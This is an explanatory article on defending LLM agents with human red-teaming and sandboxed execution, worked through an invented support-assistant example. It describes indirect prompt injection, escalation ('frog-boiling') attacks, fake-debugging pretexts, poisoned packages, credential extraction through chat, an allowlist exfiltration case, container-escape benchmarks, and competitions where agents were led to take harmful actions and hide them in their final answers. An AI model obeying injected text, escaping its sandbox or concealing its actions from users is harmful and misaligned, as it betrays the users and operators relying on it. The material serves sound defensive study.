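# Human red-teaming and sandboxed execution for securing applications built on large language models

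## What is being tested, and why people and isolation are used together

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it. An LLM-based application combines such a model, which reads input and decides what to answer or do, with the software around it. Early chatbots could do little harm beyond producing bad text. Many applications now run code, read files, query databases and send messages, so someone who manipulates the model can cause damage directly. Developers guard against this partly through red-teaming and sandboxed execution. In red-teaming, people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In sandboxed execution, any program the model starts runs inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can read, change and reach.

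One invented example is a support assistant at a company that sells accounting software. It reads customer tickets, runs diagnostic scripts in a shell (a program that carries out typed commands), queries a customer database and sends email. Support employees use it by typing requests. Customers never talk to it directly, but their text reaches it through the tickets.

### One request, step by step

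The model in this product produces only text and cannot itself run a script or send an email. Some of its text takes the form of a tool call, a structured request to do something such as run a command or send a message to a given address. Other software, called the harness, passes text to the model, executes its tool calls and returns the results. An LLM-based application that acts in several steps, calling tools and reading the results, is called an agent. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the support assistant would follow the same one. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to find out why the customer in ticket 4127 cannot export invoices, and to write to her.

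1. The harness assembles a prompt, which is the full text that the model will receive. It contains the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the employee's message.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. Software converts the text into tokens (numbers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary), the model produces new tokens, and software converts those back into text.
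3. The result is either a final answer or a tool call. Here it is a call to open ticket 4127.
4. The harness opens the ticket and appends its contents to the prompt.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model. The next output is a call to run a diagnostic script, then one to look up the customer's record, then one to send an email. Each time, the harness executes the call and appends the result.
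6. The loop stops when the model produces a message to the employee instead of a tool call, for example that a damaged file had blocked the export and the customer now has a fix.

Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it reaches that last message. Each new prompt repeats the previous one unchanged and adds to it, at least until the harness replaces a long history with a summary. A sentence from the ticket is therefore still in the prompt when the model writes the email. The final message is also an incomplete record of the work, because by then the tool calls have changed files, records or mailboxes.

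In Codex, the sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, and tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. If the company built its support assistant the same way, the diagnostic scripts would run in isolation, but the database queries and emails would not.

### Instructions and data in the same channel

By the time the assistant writes its email, the prompt holds text from the developer, the employee, the customer and the diagnostic script. Codex assigns each item a role and gives the most weight to system, then developer, user and assistant. But this weighting is not a barrier. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why by comparing the problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of database language into an ordinary web form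 and the database executes it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database can never interpret that text as a command.

A language model has no mechanism for keeping instructions separate from data. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whether they come from a developer's order or a stranger's remark. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) likewise writes that generative models "combine the data and instruction channels".

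Prompt injection is text that takes advantage of this to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, as NIST defines it, the attacker is the application's own user, who types in the instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the model will read, such as a document, a web page or the result of a tool call. A support employee who tries to talk the assistant into showing records she has no right to see is attempting direct injection. A customer who adds a line to a ticket telling the assistant to send the account list to an outside address is attempting indirect injection, and the employee who asks about that ticket has done nothing wrong. The same line could arrive in a log file that the diagnostic script prints, if customers can influence the log's contents.

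Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, and on test applications they built on GPT-4. When a user let Bing's sidebar read the current web page, it followed instructions on that page even if the user could not see them. They also warned about assistants that can read and send email and access personal data, much like the support assistant. An injected message could make such an assistant email the same text to others, spreading between mailboxes like a computer worm.

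David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program with wide permissions that someone with few permissions tricks into acting for them. A simple way to estimate the possible harm is therefore to ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. In the case of the support assistant, anyone who can file a ticket is a potential attacker, and could run commands, read customer records and send mail in the company's name.

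Developers can make injection harder by training models to prioritize trusted instructions, marking the untrusted passages in a prompt, and running detectors over incoming text. NIST concluded in March 2025 that the available measures did not offer full protection, and David C, arguing from how the models work rather than from measurements, thinks it very possible that no measure ever will. Newer models do resist injection better, but people with enough time and expertise can still subvert nearly all frontier models, according to *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, a July 2026 post by NVIDIA's red team.

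NIST and David C draw much the same design rule from this. Developers should assume that an injection will eventually succeed, and limit its consequences. David C adds that the limits should be deterministic controls, which ordinary software or hardware enforces whatever the model outputs. A sandbox qualifies, but an instruction in the prompt not to do anything dangerous does not.

### Where the two practices come from

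The "red" in red-teaming refers to the Soviet Red Army. The Parallax's *Why cybersecurity’s future may be in the hands of the devil’s advocate*, an interview, dates the term to the 1960s, when analysts began using war games to study adversaries about whom they had incomplete information. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the idea further back, to the Prussian military's tactical war games in the early 19th century. The practice spread from the military to computer security and then to AI. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* called red teams a potentially powerful tool for understanding risks, but judged the Pentagon's record of using them "mixed at best".

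A sandbox is an isolated environment for running code, meant to keep any damage inside it. Programmers have long needed to run other people's code that they don't trust. Java confined the small programs that web pages delivered to a browser, and Android separates apps by giving each its own user identity in the operating system. Security researchers also use isolation to study malware, running it in a copy of the kind of machine it targets and watching what it does. An agent's code is unusual because the model writes commands on the spot, possibly under the influence of a stranger's text, and often nobody reads them before they run. Barriers range from ordinary operating-system permissions to a separate virtual machine, and they differ considerably in strength.

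The term "red-teaming" has become less precise since people began applying it to AI. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) defines it broadly, as a methodical search for a system's safety and security weaknesses from an adversary's point of view, and notes that what counts as AI red-teaming is still unclear. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes questions that would make the term more precise, including which threat model the team is probing and what will count as success. For the support assistant, the adversary might be a customer who can only file tickets, and success might be getting another customer's record out of the company.

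Tests of an application that can take actions should cover the whole product. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) compares 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on conventional cyber red-teaming. None of the conventional papers mentioned a team exploiting an AI component. AI red teams would test more thoroughly if they also considered non-AI components. This seems especially true for agents, since an attack on the support assistant could begin with a sentence in a ticket and end by exploiting a carelessly set database permission. A team that knew only one half of the system would probably miss such an attack.

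### The two jobs of a sandbox

In the live product, a sandbox limits the damage an attack can do. If an injected ticket makes the support assistant run a hostile script, a well-built sandbox stops the script from reading customer files, altering the host machine or connecting freely to the internet. A common policy is to block all outgoing network traffic, called egress, except to an allowlist of permitted destinations. But the sandbox must still let the assistant use the real customer records and mailboxes it needs to do its job, and an attacker who controls the assistant has the same access.

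In testing, a sandbox lets people carry an attack through to its effect without hurting anyone. They work on a test replica, a copy of the application with invented data and stand-in services, such as fictitious customer records and a mail server that delivers to nobody. The need to limit harm from testing is older than agents. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes red teams as attacking an organisation's systems "with some limitations to prevent lasting damage". On a live system, those limitations would often make the testers stop just before the most informative step.

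Testers let the model's tool calls execute and then check what changed, because the model's words are weak evidence of harm. If a transcript contains a call to email the customer list, the list may never have been sent, since the mail server might have rejected the address or the database might have returned nothing. The assistant can also end with a polite refusal after an earlier tool call has already sent the data.

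The replica should include a faithful copy of the live sandbox, since the testers attack that too. It also needs an outer boundary around everything, because the testers may well break out of the sandbox. The outer boundary can also fail, as it did in several tests during 2026, with real organisations on the other side.

Some designs separate the two jobs in time. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA research shows how agentic AI fails under attack* describes a framework that first runs attacks in a sandbox to discover risks. Developers then deploy defences, and monitoring continues during live operation. The attackers in that framework are automated agents, but the same order makes sense for human testers.

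### What people find and what isolation limits

NVIDIA's red team spent six months assessing agents that ranged from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. The exploitable agents typically shared the same failings: too many people could use them, their tools could run arbitrary code, nothing restricted outbound network traffic, and credentials were stored in plain text where the agent could read them. The testers did much of their work by talking to the agents. They often claimed to be "debugging" or to be administrators, and the agents regularly complied. In other cases, they hid an attack inside a routine task.

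Designers can block any of these approaches once they have seen it, but there are infinitely many ways to reword an attack, as David C notes when discussing filters for known bad phrases. Finding new attacks takes someone who can invent a plausible story, notice how the agent responds and try something else.

Isolation limited what the testers could do after a successful attack. Where strict egress controls were in force, NVIDIA's testers had to work entirely through the agent. They had to keep it on task, get past output filters and restart sessions after it began to refuse, which slowed them down and made the results less reliable. Even with the network closed, they sometimes led agents, over several exchanges, to print secrets in the chat window, because the secrets were inside the isolated environment and the chat was a permitted way out. NVIDIA's post reports no success rates, and the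 company makes one of the sandboxes it recommends, so the post is better evidence of how such attacks unfold than of how often they work.

People find attacks that the designers did not foresee, and isolation limits what a successful attack can reach. Each also tests the other. A tester who extracts a credential through the chat has exposed a mistake in the isolation, because the credential should not have been left in the isolated environment. Running the attack in a replica shows whether the conversation would lead to harm or whether the controls would prevent it.

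A team testing the support assistant might spend a week persuading it to run hostile commands and find that the sandbox around the shell contains all of them. Another tester might then file a ticket asking for a copy of a different customer's invoices. If the database returns the invoices and the mail server sends them, the data has leaked by a route the shell sandbox doesn't cover.

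## How a sandbox confines what the model executes

The sandbox around the support assistant's shell consists of separate controls that each check something different. We can see them by following the diagnostic script that the assistant runs for ticket 4127, from the model's output to the result that goes back into the prompt.

### One command, layer by layer

The model outputs a tool call that names the shell tool and contains the text of a command. Before anything runs, the harness makes the first checks at the tool interface. It can confirm that this employee may use the shell, that the call has the right form and that the command is on a list of permitted ones. If the call fails a check, the harness can refuse it or ask a person to approve it.

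The harness then passes the command into the sandbox, but the harness may stay outside. Inspect, a free framework for testing models from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), works this way. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of Inspect's documentation, warns that setting up a sandbox does not move a tool's own code into it. Any work the shell tool does before it hands over the command runs with the harness's permissions.

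Inside the sandbox, the command becomes a process, or running program. To open a file, start another program or send data, a process must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel can refuse any such request. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for developers using the company's agent software, gives an example of a hardened configuration that runs the process as an ordinary user, removes its administrative privileges, prevents it from gaining new ones and blocks system calls that the work doesn't need. The ordinary user account is not enough by itself, since UK AISI notes that a capable model may be able to become the administrator within its own sandbox.

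The process can access only the directories that its configuration exposes. For ticket 4127, these might be a read-only folder of diagnostic scripts, a copy of the damaged invoice file, and a scratch folder that exists only in memory. Read-only folders can still leak secrets, because developers often leave passwords and keys in configuration files next to their code. Write access to the host machine is more dangerous, because an agent that can change even one host folder might rewrite the settings that determine what the next sandbox allows. Inspect therefore blocks write access to the host by default.

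The script should be able to connect to other machines only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays traffic to destinations on an allowlist. The proxy can also add a password or key to a request, so that the script never handles the credential.

A faulty or hostile script can also do damage by using up the machine's resources. The example in Anthropic's guide limits the script to 2 GB of memory, two processors and 100 processes. Inspect lets the tool set a time limit and by default returns at most 10 MB of a command's output. If the output is longer, Inspect's built-in sandboxes discard the beginning without raising an error. A tester who searches the output for a planted secret (a fake credential whose appearance outside its proper place proves a leak) can therefore miss it if it was in the discarded part.

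The harness appends the output to the prompt, and the model continues. By this point, the command should already be recorded somewhere the process cannot alter the record. Inspect's trace logs record when each command began and ended, and a proxy can log every request that passed through it.

Finally, the harness destroys the sandbox, and the next ticket gets a new one. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for running agents on large groups of servers, recommends one sandbox per session because a sandbox shared by several users can carry contamination from one to the next. Old sandboxes also accumulate credentials, proprietary code and leftover scripts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) therefore suggests either creating a fresh environment for each task or rebuilding it on a fixed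 schedule, such as weekly for virtual machines.

If the assistant's mail tool runs outside the sandbox, it needs its own limits, such as a rule that it may send mail only to the address on the customer's record.

### Five isolation technologies

Developers can build these layers with several technologies, which differ mainly in how much of the host machine's software a hostile program can interact with directly.

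*Operating-system restrictions*, such as Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux, apply a policy to one process and any processes it starts. The program runs directly on the host machine, and the kernel blocks whatever the policy forbids.

A *container* gives the process its own view of files, other processes and the network, but the process's system calls still go to the host's kernel. Docker is the best-known tool for making containers.

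A *user-space kernel* is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program between the process and the host. In gVisor, an open-source example, this program carries out the process's system calls itself instead of passing them to the host kernel. It still makes some system calls to the host, but a strict filter limits these, and a separate helper opens files on its behalf.

A *virtual machine* imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel, using features built into the processor. A program on the host, called the hypervisor or virtual machine monitor, creates it. A *micro virtual machine* (microVM) leaves out most of the imitated devices, so it starts faster and gives an attacker less code to attack. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, reports that Amazon's cloud service and the agent platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox run customers' code in Firecracker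 microVMs. A *full virtual machine* imitates more devices and can run a general-purpose operating system.

| Technology | What it shares with the host | Cost in speed and convenience | Fault that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel, and any files and programs the policy permits | Almost no delay; someone has to write a careful policy | A kernel bug, or a policy that permits too much |
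| Container | The kernel | Little delay; needs a packaged file system and many settings | A kernel bug, a bug in the container software, or a careless setting |
| User-space kernel | The host kernel, but only through the intermediary | Slow when a program opens many files; some programs don't run properly | A bug in the intermediary, and then a way past the limits on the intermediary itself |
| MicroVM | The processor and a small virtual machine monitor | A short boot for each sandbox; more to set up than a container | A bug in the virtual machine monitor |
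| Full virtual machine | The processor and a larger hypervisor with more imitated devices | The longest boot and the most memory | A bug in the hypervisor or an imitated device |

A setting that shares too much, such as a writable host folder, can undo any of the five.

The delays are mostly small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and 20 to 40 percent to sequential file reads, while each call to the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. According to Anthropic's guide, pure computation runs at full speed under gVisor, but programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. A diagnostic script that scans thousands of small files might therefore be too slow to use, though one that reads a single log would hardly be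 affected.

Firecracker boots in under 125 milliseconds according to Anthropic, and in the low hundreds of milliseconds according to *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes an agent sandbox built on it. Either delay is tolerable when a model call comes before each command, but less so when very short commands run in quick succession. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs can be too much machinery for a Python command that lasts 50 milliseconds. Sandlock relies on operating-system restrictions instead and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds, though that figure is a design goal, not a measurement.

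Inconvenience may be the better argument against the stronger options. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company first ran Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, entirely inside a virtual machine. Any failure during startup made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the harness out and left only code execution inside. Corporate customers also found that the software they use to detect suspicious activity on employees' computers could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can now retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

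Containers are widely considered weaker than virtual machines for confining untrusted code. The usual reason, given in MITRE's *MID 015*, an entry in a catalogue of protections for embedded devices, is that a kernel typically offers an attacker more to work on than a hypervisor does. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Oxford and AISI, tested models in deliberately weakened containers and found that they could readily exploit known misconfigurations. No model solved the hardest cases in the first round of tests, but a newer model soon solved every case at least once. The paper also cites advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a hypervisor as the bare minimum and to use containers inside it to remove unneeded privileges.

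The ranking of the other options is less settled. Anthropic rates both gVisor and virtual machines as excellent if set up correctly, but notes that a virtual machine is only as secure as its hypervisor and device software. NVIDIA prefers full virtualization and describes gVisor's guarantees as "different and potentially weaker". *SideKernel* leaves open how a microVM compares with a kernel-enforced policy such as Seatbelt, because the answer depends on the attacker. These are judgements about architecture, and none of the three sources tested the technologies against each other.

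A plain container would be hard to justify for the support assistant, because a hostile ticket might influence a command, and a single kernel bug could then expose the whole server. Either gVisor or a microVM would add another barrier, and the employee waiting for an answer would probably not notice the delay.

### Why the place of enforcement matters

A list of permitted commands is a weaker control than it looks, because it works at the tool interface, where the harness can check only the text of the command. Once the program starts, the harness no longer controls what it does. A test runner, for instance, executes whatever code is in the project's test files, so a company that allows the test runner has in effect allowed any code that someone can get into those files. NVIDIA concludes that restrictions belong at the operating-system level, where they cover every process in the sandbox,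 however it started.

The sandboxed program must also be unable to change the restrictions. Many agents read configuration files that can contain commands, some of which run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA would therefore block an agent from editing its configuration even when the user approves the edit, so the user would have to make the change by hand.

When code runs can matter too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which code ran before the user had agreed. Anthropic explains that in the most direct case, the program read the folder's settings during startup, and those settings could include commands. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making the program wait for the user's answer before reading the settings.

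Developers often rely on a model to prevent harm, either by forbidding dangerous actions in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or by having a second model check each command before it runs. NVIDIA's testers routinely got past both. The second model can be manipulated in the same way as the first, and it may not flag a routine request to install a package as suspicious.

Some of these defences are good, but they don't stop everything. Anthropic reports that in a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1 percent of the time with a single attempt, and 5 or 6 percent of the time when they could make 100 attempts and adapt each time. Claude Code has a mode in which a model approves commands in place of the user. It wrongly blocks about 0.4 percent of harmless commands and misses about 17 percent of "overeager"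 actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted. The 17 percent does not measure resistance to a deliberate attacker, who could keep rewording a command until the model approved it.

People are also unreliable judges. Claude Code users approved roughly 93 percent of the permission requests they saw, and paid less attention as the requests piled up. After Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox that let the agent work freely within set limits, permission requests fell by 84 percent.

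Suppose a ticket contains an injected instruction for the support assistant to upload the customer list to an outside server. The system prompt may not stop the upload, and a judge may not flag the command as harmful. If the sandbox has no route to that server, the upload fails however persuasive the ticket is. But a deterministic control like this applies its rule regardless of purpose, so it also blocks legitimate connections to unlisted servers and allows harmful ones to listed servers. Models remain useful for questions that no fixed rule can answer, such as whether a drafted email responds to the ticket. Anthropic uses its approving model as an additional layer inside a sandbox and advises against replacing the sandbox with it.

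Anthropic's products also differ in whether a command can be exempted from the sandbox's restrictions. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether the restrictions apply to each command, so a tired user or a convincing injection might get a command run without them. The first version of Cowork had no such process, so neither a user nor an injection could obtain an exemption. Anthropic bases the choice partly on the users, because programmers can often tell what a command will do and office workers usually can't.

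### Default-deny egress, and what a permitted service adds

A default-deny policy blocks all outbound traffic except to destinations on an allowlist. One way to enforce it is to give the sandbox no network connection. In the setup Anthropic's guide describes, a container's only way out is a local link to a proxy on the host. If the diagnostic script needs the company's billing service, it sends its request to the proxy, which checks the service's name against the allowlist and either forwards or refuses the request. The script cannot change the allowlist because it is stored outside the container.

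A developer can easily undo such a policy by accident. Inspect generates a configuration with the network switched off only if the developer doesn't supply one. A developer's own configuration replaces Inspect's completely, and Docker allows outgoing connections to the internet by default. Someone who writes a configuration only to raise the memory limit could therefore open the network by leaving out the line that disables it.

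Lookups of internet addresses can also carry data out, so NVIDIA recommends restricting them to designated trusted servers. A simple proxy enforces the allowlist using the destination name that the program in the sandbox supplies, and it cannot read encrypted traffic to verify that name. A program that supplies a false name may therefore be able to reach a destination outside the allowlist. A proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic gives a stronger guarantee, but it requires developers to install and maintain special certificates in every sandbox.

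Even a proxy that identifies each destination correctly can't control what the service there can do. Suppose the accounting company keeps old invoices with a large cloud storage provider and adds that provider to the allowlist. An attacker could rent storage from the same provider and use a hostile script to copy a customer's invoices into that account, and every connection would go to a permitted address. If the provider also fetches web pages or forwards messages on request, code in the sandbox can use it to do those things too.

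Something very similar happened with Cowork, whose allowlist included Anthropic's servers because the product needs them to work. A third party showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic now regards an allowlist entry as "a capability grant", because it makes every function of the permitted service available to an attacker.

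Anthropic's fix does more than restrict where requests can go. A new proxy in the virtual machine lets a request through to Anthropic only if it carries the credential issued to that session, so an attacker's key no longer works. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere.

The support company could apply the same idea to its storage provider by permitting only file reads from the company's own account. It would probably need a proxy for this, because none of the isolation tools that *Sandlock* compares can by themselves distinguish between different kinds of web request to the same service. A custom proxy is also a risk. In Anthropic's products, the hypervisors and other standard components held up, but the allowlist proxy that Anthropic had built itself failed.

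### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

The diagnostic script may have to log in to the billing database, and the simplest way to supply the password is in an environment variable. Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to any program it starts. Developers like them for secrets because the secret need never be saved to disk. NVIDIA's red team considers that reasonable when only the developer's own code runs in the environment. But an agent with a shell can list all the variables with one ordinary command. The list then becomes part of the prompt, and the model may repeat it to whoever is asking.

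Saving the password in a file is no better. NVIDIA found credentials in code repositories, command histories and the places where command-line tools routinely store them.

Keeping the password outside the sandbox altogether is safer. The script sends its request without the password, and the proxy adds it before forwarding the request. An attacker who takes over the script cannot copy the password and use it later from elsewhere. But while the attacker controls the script, the proxy will still add the password to any request its rules permit.

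For that reason the credential should allow as little as possible. An access token is a temporary credential, unrelated to the tokens that a language model processes. For ticket 4127, a separate service called a token broker could issue an access token that permits reading one customer's export log for ten minutes, and could cancel it when the script finishes. A thief who stole the token could read only that log for a few minutes, whereas a stolen database password might expose every customer's records until someone noticed and changed it.

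The broker has to get the customer number for the token from a trustworthy source. If it accepts whatever number the assistant gives it, a ticket containing injected instructions can name a different customer. The broker should look up the number in the ticket system, using the account that filed the ticket.

Cowork uses a version of this arrangement. The user's login details stay in the host computer's password store, and the virtual machine receives a more limited token for the session. Cancelling that token does not affect the user's login.

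Commercial sandboxes may not offer all of this by default. *Tracekit Box* compares several products and finds that none, as shipped, keeps credentials outside the sandbox while letting the agent use them, and none records its network decisions in a form an outsider could verify. The paper uses this comparison to introduce a competing design, so a buyer should check each product's current features.

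### Choosing and ranking the controls

UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025) introduces a set of add-ons for Inspect and a protocol that classifies a test's isolation on three axes. *Tooling* isolation limits which tools the model has and whether it can run code, *host* isolation aims to prevent it from breaking out into the underlying machine, and *network* isolation limits which outside systems it can contact. The add-ons support Docker containers for simple cases, Kubernetes (software that manages many containers at once) for more complex environments, and Proxmox virtual machines for high-risk tests.

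Scoring each axis separately prevents a strong result on one from hiding a weak result on another. A virtual machine with open internet access scores well on host isolation and badly on network isolation. The support assistant could have a shell that scores well on both and an unrestricted email tool, which would lower its tooling score.

NVIDIA's red team ranks specific controls for agents in a company, in what it calls rough order of importance:

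1. Let only specific, authenticated people use the agent.
2. Run arbitrary commands only in a sandbox that developers have hardened against escape, and that cannot change its own configuration.
3. Deny network egress by default, and allow only what the task needs, at every boundary the agent touches.
4. Keep secrets out of storage and environment variables that the agent can reach. Use a secrets manager and, where possible, a broker that issues short-lived, limited tokens.
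5. Install software packages only from validated repositories.
6. Give the agent only the tools that its job requires, and examine closely any tool that executes code, writes data or uses the network.
7. Limit persistent storage, and never let the agent write to a place from which another program will later execute files.
8. Use recent, highly capable models, especially as judges, because they can be harder to manipulate.

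The choice of model ranks last, which fits the team's experience that people can eventually use prompts to bypass nearly any model's safeguards. The ranking reflects the agents that NVIDIA tested, most of which employees used through a chat window. Access control ranks first because too many employees could instruct those agents.

The support assistant's most likely attackers are customers, who never log in to it, so restricting who may use it would stop a curious colleague but not a hostile ticket. For this product, the sandbox, the network policy and the credentials deserve more attention than the first item on the list. NVIDIA's own January guidance on coding agents also treats indirect injection as the main threat, but it has different priorities. Its three mandatory controls are limits on network egress, a ban on writing files outside the agent's working folder, and a ban on changing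 configuration files anywhere.

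## How human testers attack an application that can act

Every control in a sandbox is based on an assumption about what an attacker will try. Human testers check those assumptions by attacking a test copy of the application. Much of their work is reading what the agent did and deciding what to try next.

### The working cycle

The tester starts by mapping the application. For the support assistant, the tester lists its tools and finds out which account each tool uses, what that account can read or change, and where the tool's results go. The tester also lists everyone whose text can reach the prompt, whether through requests, tickets or log files. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recommends telling human testers about every defence in the system, in line with the usual security assumption that an attacker knows the design.

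The tester uses this map to form a hypothesis, for example that the assistant will look up any customer a ticket names, even if someone else filed the ticket. The tester also decides in advance what would prove it, such as a planted secret from customer B's record appearing in an email to customer A.

A first probe can be mild, such as a ticket from customer A that mentions customer B's company in passing. The tester reads the assistant's reply and the tool calls it made. If the assistant looked up B's record but didn't mention it, the hypothesis is half confirmed. A refusal is also useful. If the assistant says it can discuss invoices only with the account holder, the tester learns which rule it is applying and can use the next ticket to test how it decides who the account holder is.

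Nasr and colleagues describe the attack cycle as four repeated steps: propose an input, score the result, select the most promising attempts, and update the approach. They say automated attacks follow the same steps, with software replacing human judgement.

Testers also look for ways to chain failures together, because one failure alone often does no harm. Suppose the support assistant may send mail only to the address on a customer's record. A tester finds that the assistant accepts a ticket sender's claim to be the account holder's colleague, that its database tool can update contact details as well as read them, and that nobody is notified when an address changes. A reviewer might call each of these minor. Together, they let a stranger file one ticket to change customer B's address to their own and another to request B's invoices. The assistant can then send the invoices to the stranger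 without breaking the mail rule.

After a success like this, the tester restores the replica and runs the chain again to see whether it works reliably. Repairing one flaw at a time shows which repairs would stop the chain.

### Four weaknesses that NVIDIA kept finding

During NVIDIA's six months of assessments, the red team typically found the same four weaknesses in exploitable agents, whatever framework the developers had used.

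The most common weakness was a lack of access control. Several agents held an individual employee's credentials but answered any authorised user of the internal network. The testers could misuse that employee's access through the agent, and could often also copy the credentials and use them elsewhere. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test.

NVIDIA rates tools that can run arbitrary code as the most dangerous weakness. Developers like to give an agent a shell because one general tool replaces many specific ones, but anyone who can influence the model's output may then be able to run commands. Removing the shell doesn't always solve the problem, because an agent that can only write files may still be able to put an attacker's commands in a settings file that another program later executes.

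Without egress controls, testers could open a direct connection to the machine running the agent and run commands on it themselves, without having to manipulate the model. If the agent had access to credentials stored in plain text, testers could then use them to get into other systems.

If an agent has all four weaknesses, an attacker can talk to it, have it run a program, read the credentials, and send them out over the network. Blocking any one step helps, but the attacker may find a slower alternative, as NVIDIA's testers did when they got secrets out through the chat window.

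### Three approaches that got past the model

NVIDIA's testers had three reliable ways around system prompts that forbade risky behaviour and around models acting as judges.

Testers could give an agent a false but plausible context, such as a claim to be debugging the system. One agent that accepted such a claim wrote and ran a program that gave the testers remote control of its machine. Other agents let the testers edit the files that stored the agents' memory and standing instructions, so the false story became part of the agents' own notes. This works because the model usually has no independent way to check who is writing or why. It receives a real administrator's request and a tester's imitation as the same kind of text, and an agent that refused both would be useless to the administrator.

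Another approach was gradual escalation, which NVIDIA calls "frog-boiling" and other testers call a Crescendo attack. Each request goes only slightly further than the one before. To extract secrets, NVIDIA's testers asked for legitimate-looking work that they expected to produce errors, then steered the debugging towards the credentials, so that revealing one looked like the next step in fixing a fault. The earlier messages are still in the model's prompt, so its earlier cooperation makes the conversation look harmless. A filter that examines each message separately may find nothing wrong.

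The third approach exploited the harmful side effects of routine work. Coding agents frequently install software packages, and a package can run code during installation. If a tester has planted code in the package, an ordinary request to install it gives the tester control. A judge model tends to approve the command because the danger is in the package, not the command, and blocking installations would stop the agent from doing its job.

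Attackers who can only plant text in a document use similar ideas. In one successful injection that Nasr and colleagues collected, the attacker presented the harmful actions as an access check that the agent had to complete before it could help the user. In another, the attacker wrote that company policy required deleting a file whenever someone moved a meeting. Software that scans for injections missed the second one because, out of context, it reads like an ordinary office rule.

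### What public competitions have measured

Public competitions, in which organisers pay strangers to attack many models under the same rules, provide the success rates that NVIDIA's account lacks. Gray Swan, a security company, has hosted the largest of these in partnership with AISI and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on one held in March and April 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later one.

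| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 | 13, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Routes | Chatting with the agent, or indirect injection | Indirect injection only |
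| What counted as success | The agent broke a stated policy | In most scenarios, the agent took the harmful action and its final answer hid this |
| Attack success rate | 12.7% of sessions on average | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |

About 3 percent of attempts succeeded in each competition. The later competition used different scenarios and usually required the attack to stay hidden as well, so the similar rates don't show that agents failed to improve.

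The earlier competition's results are most useful for comparing direct attacks, which succeeded in 5.7 percent of sessions, with indirect ones, which succeeded in 27.1 percent. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, at 4.2 against 36.8 percent. The models are now old and the tools were simulated, so the exact figures are a poor guide to a current product. But the higher success rate of indirect attacks matters for the support assistant, because its customers can reach it only indirectly.

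The later competition also tested whether attacks stayed hidden, because people who use an agent tend to read only its final answer. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A planted message tells the assistant to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user receives an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. Software checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and a language model graded whether the final answer showed any sign of the attack.

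Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model. Participants succeeded in 8.5 percent of their attempts against it and broke it in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant. Only 0.5 percent of attempts against it succeeded, but participants still broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

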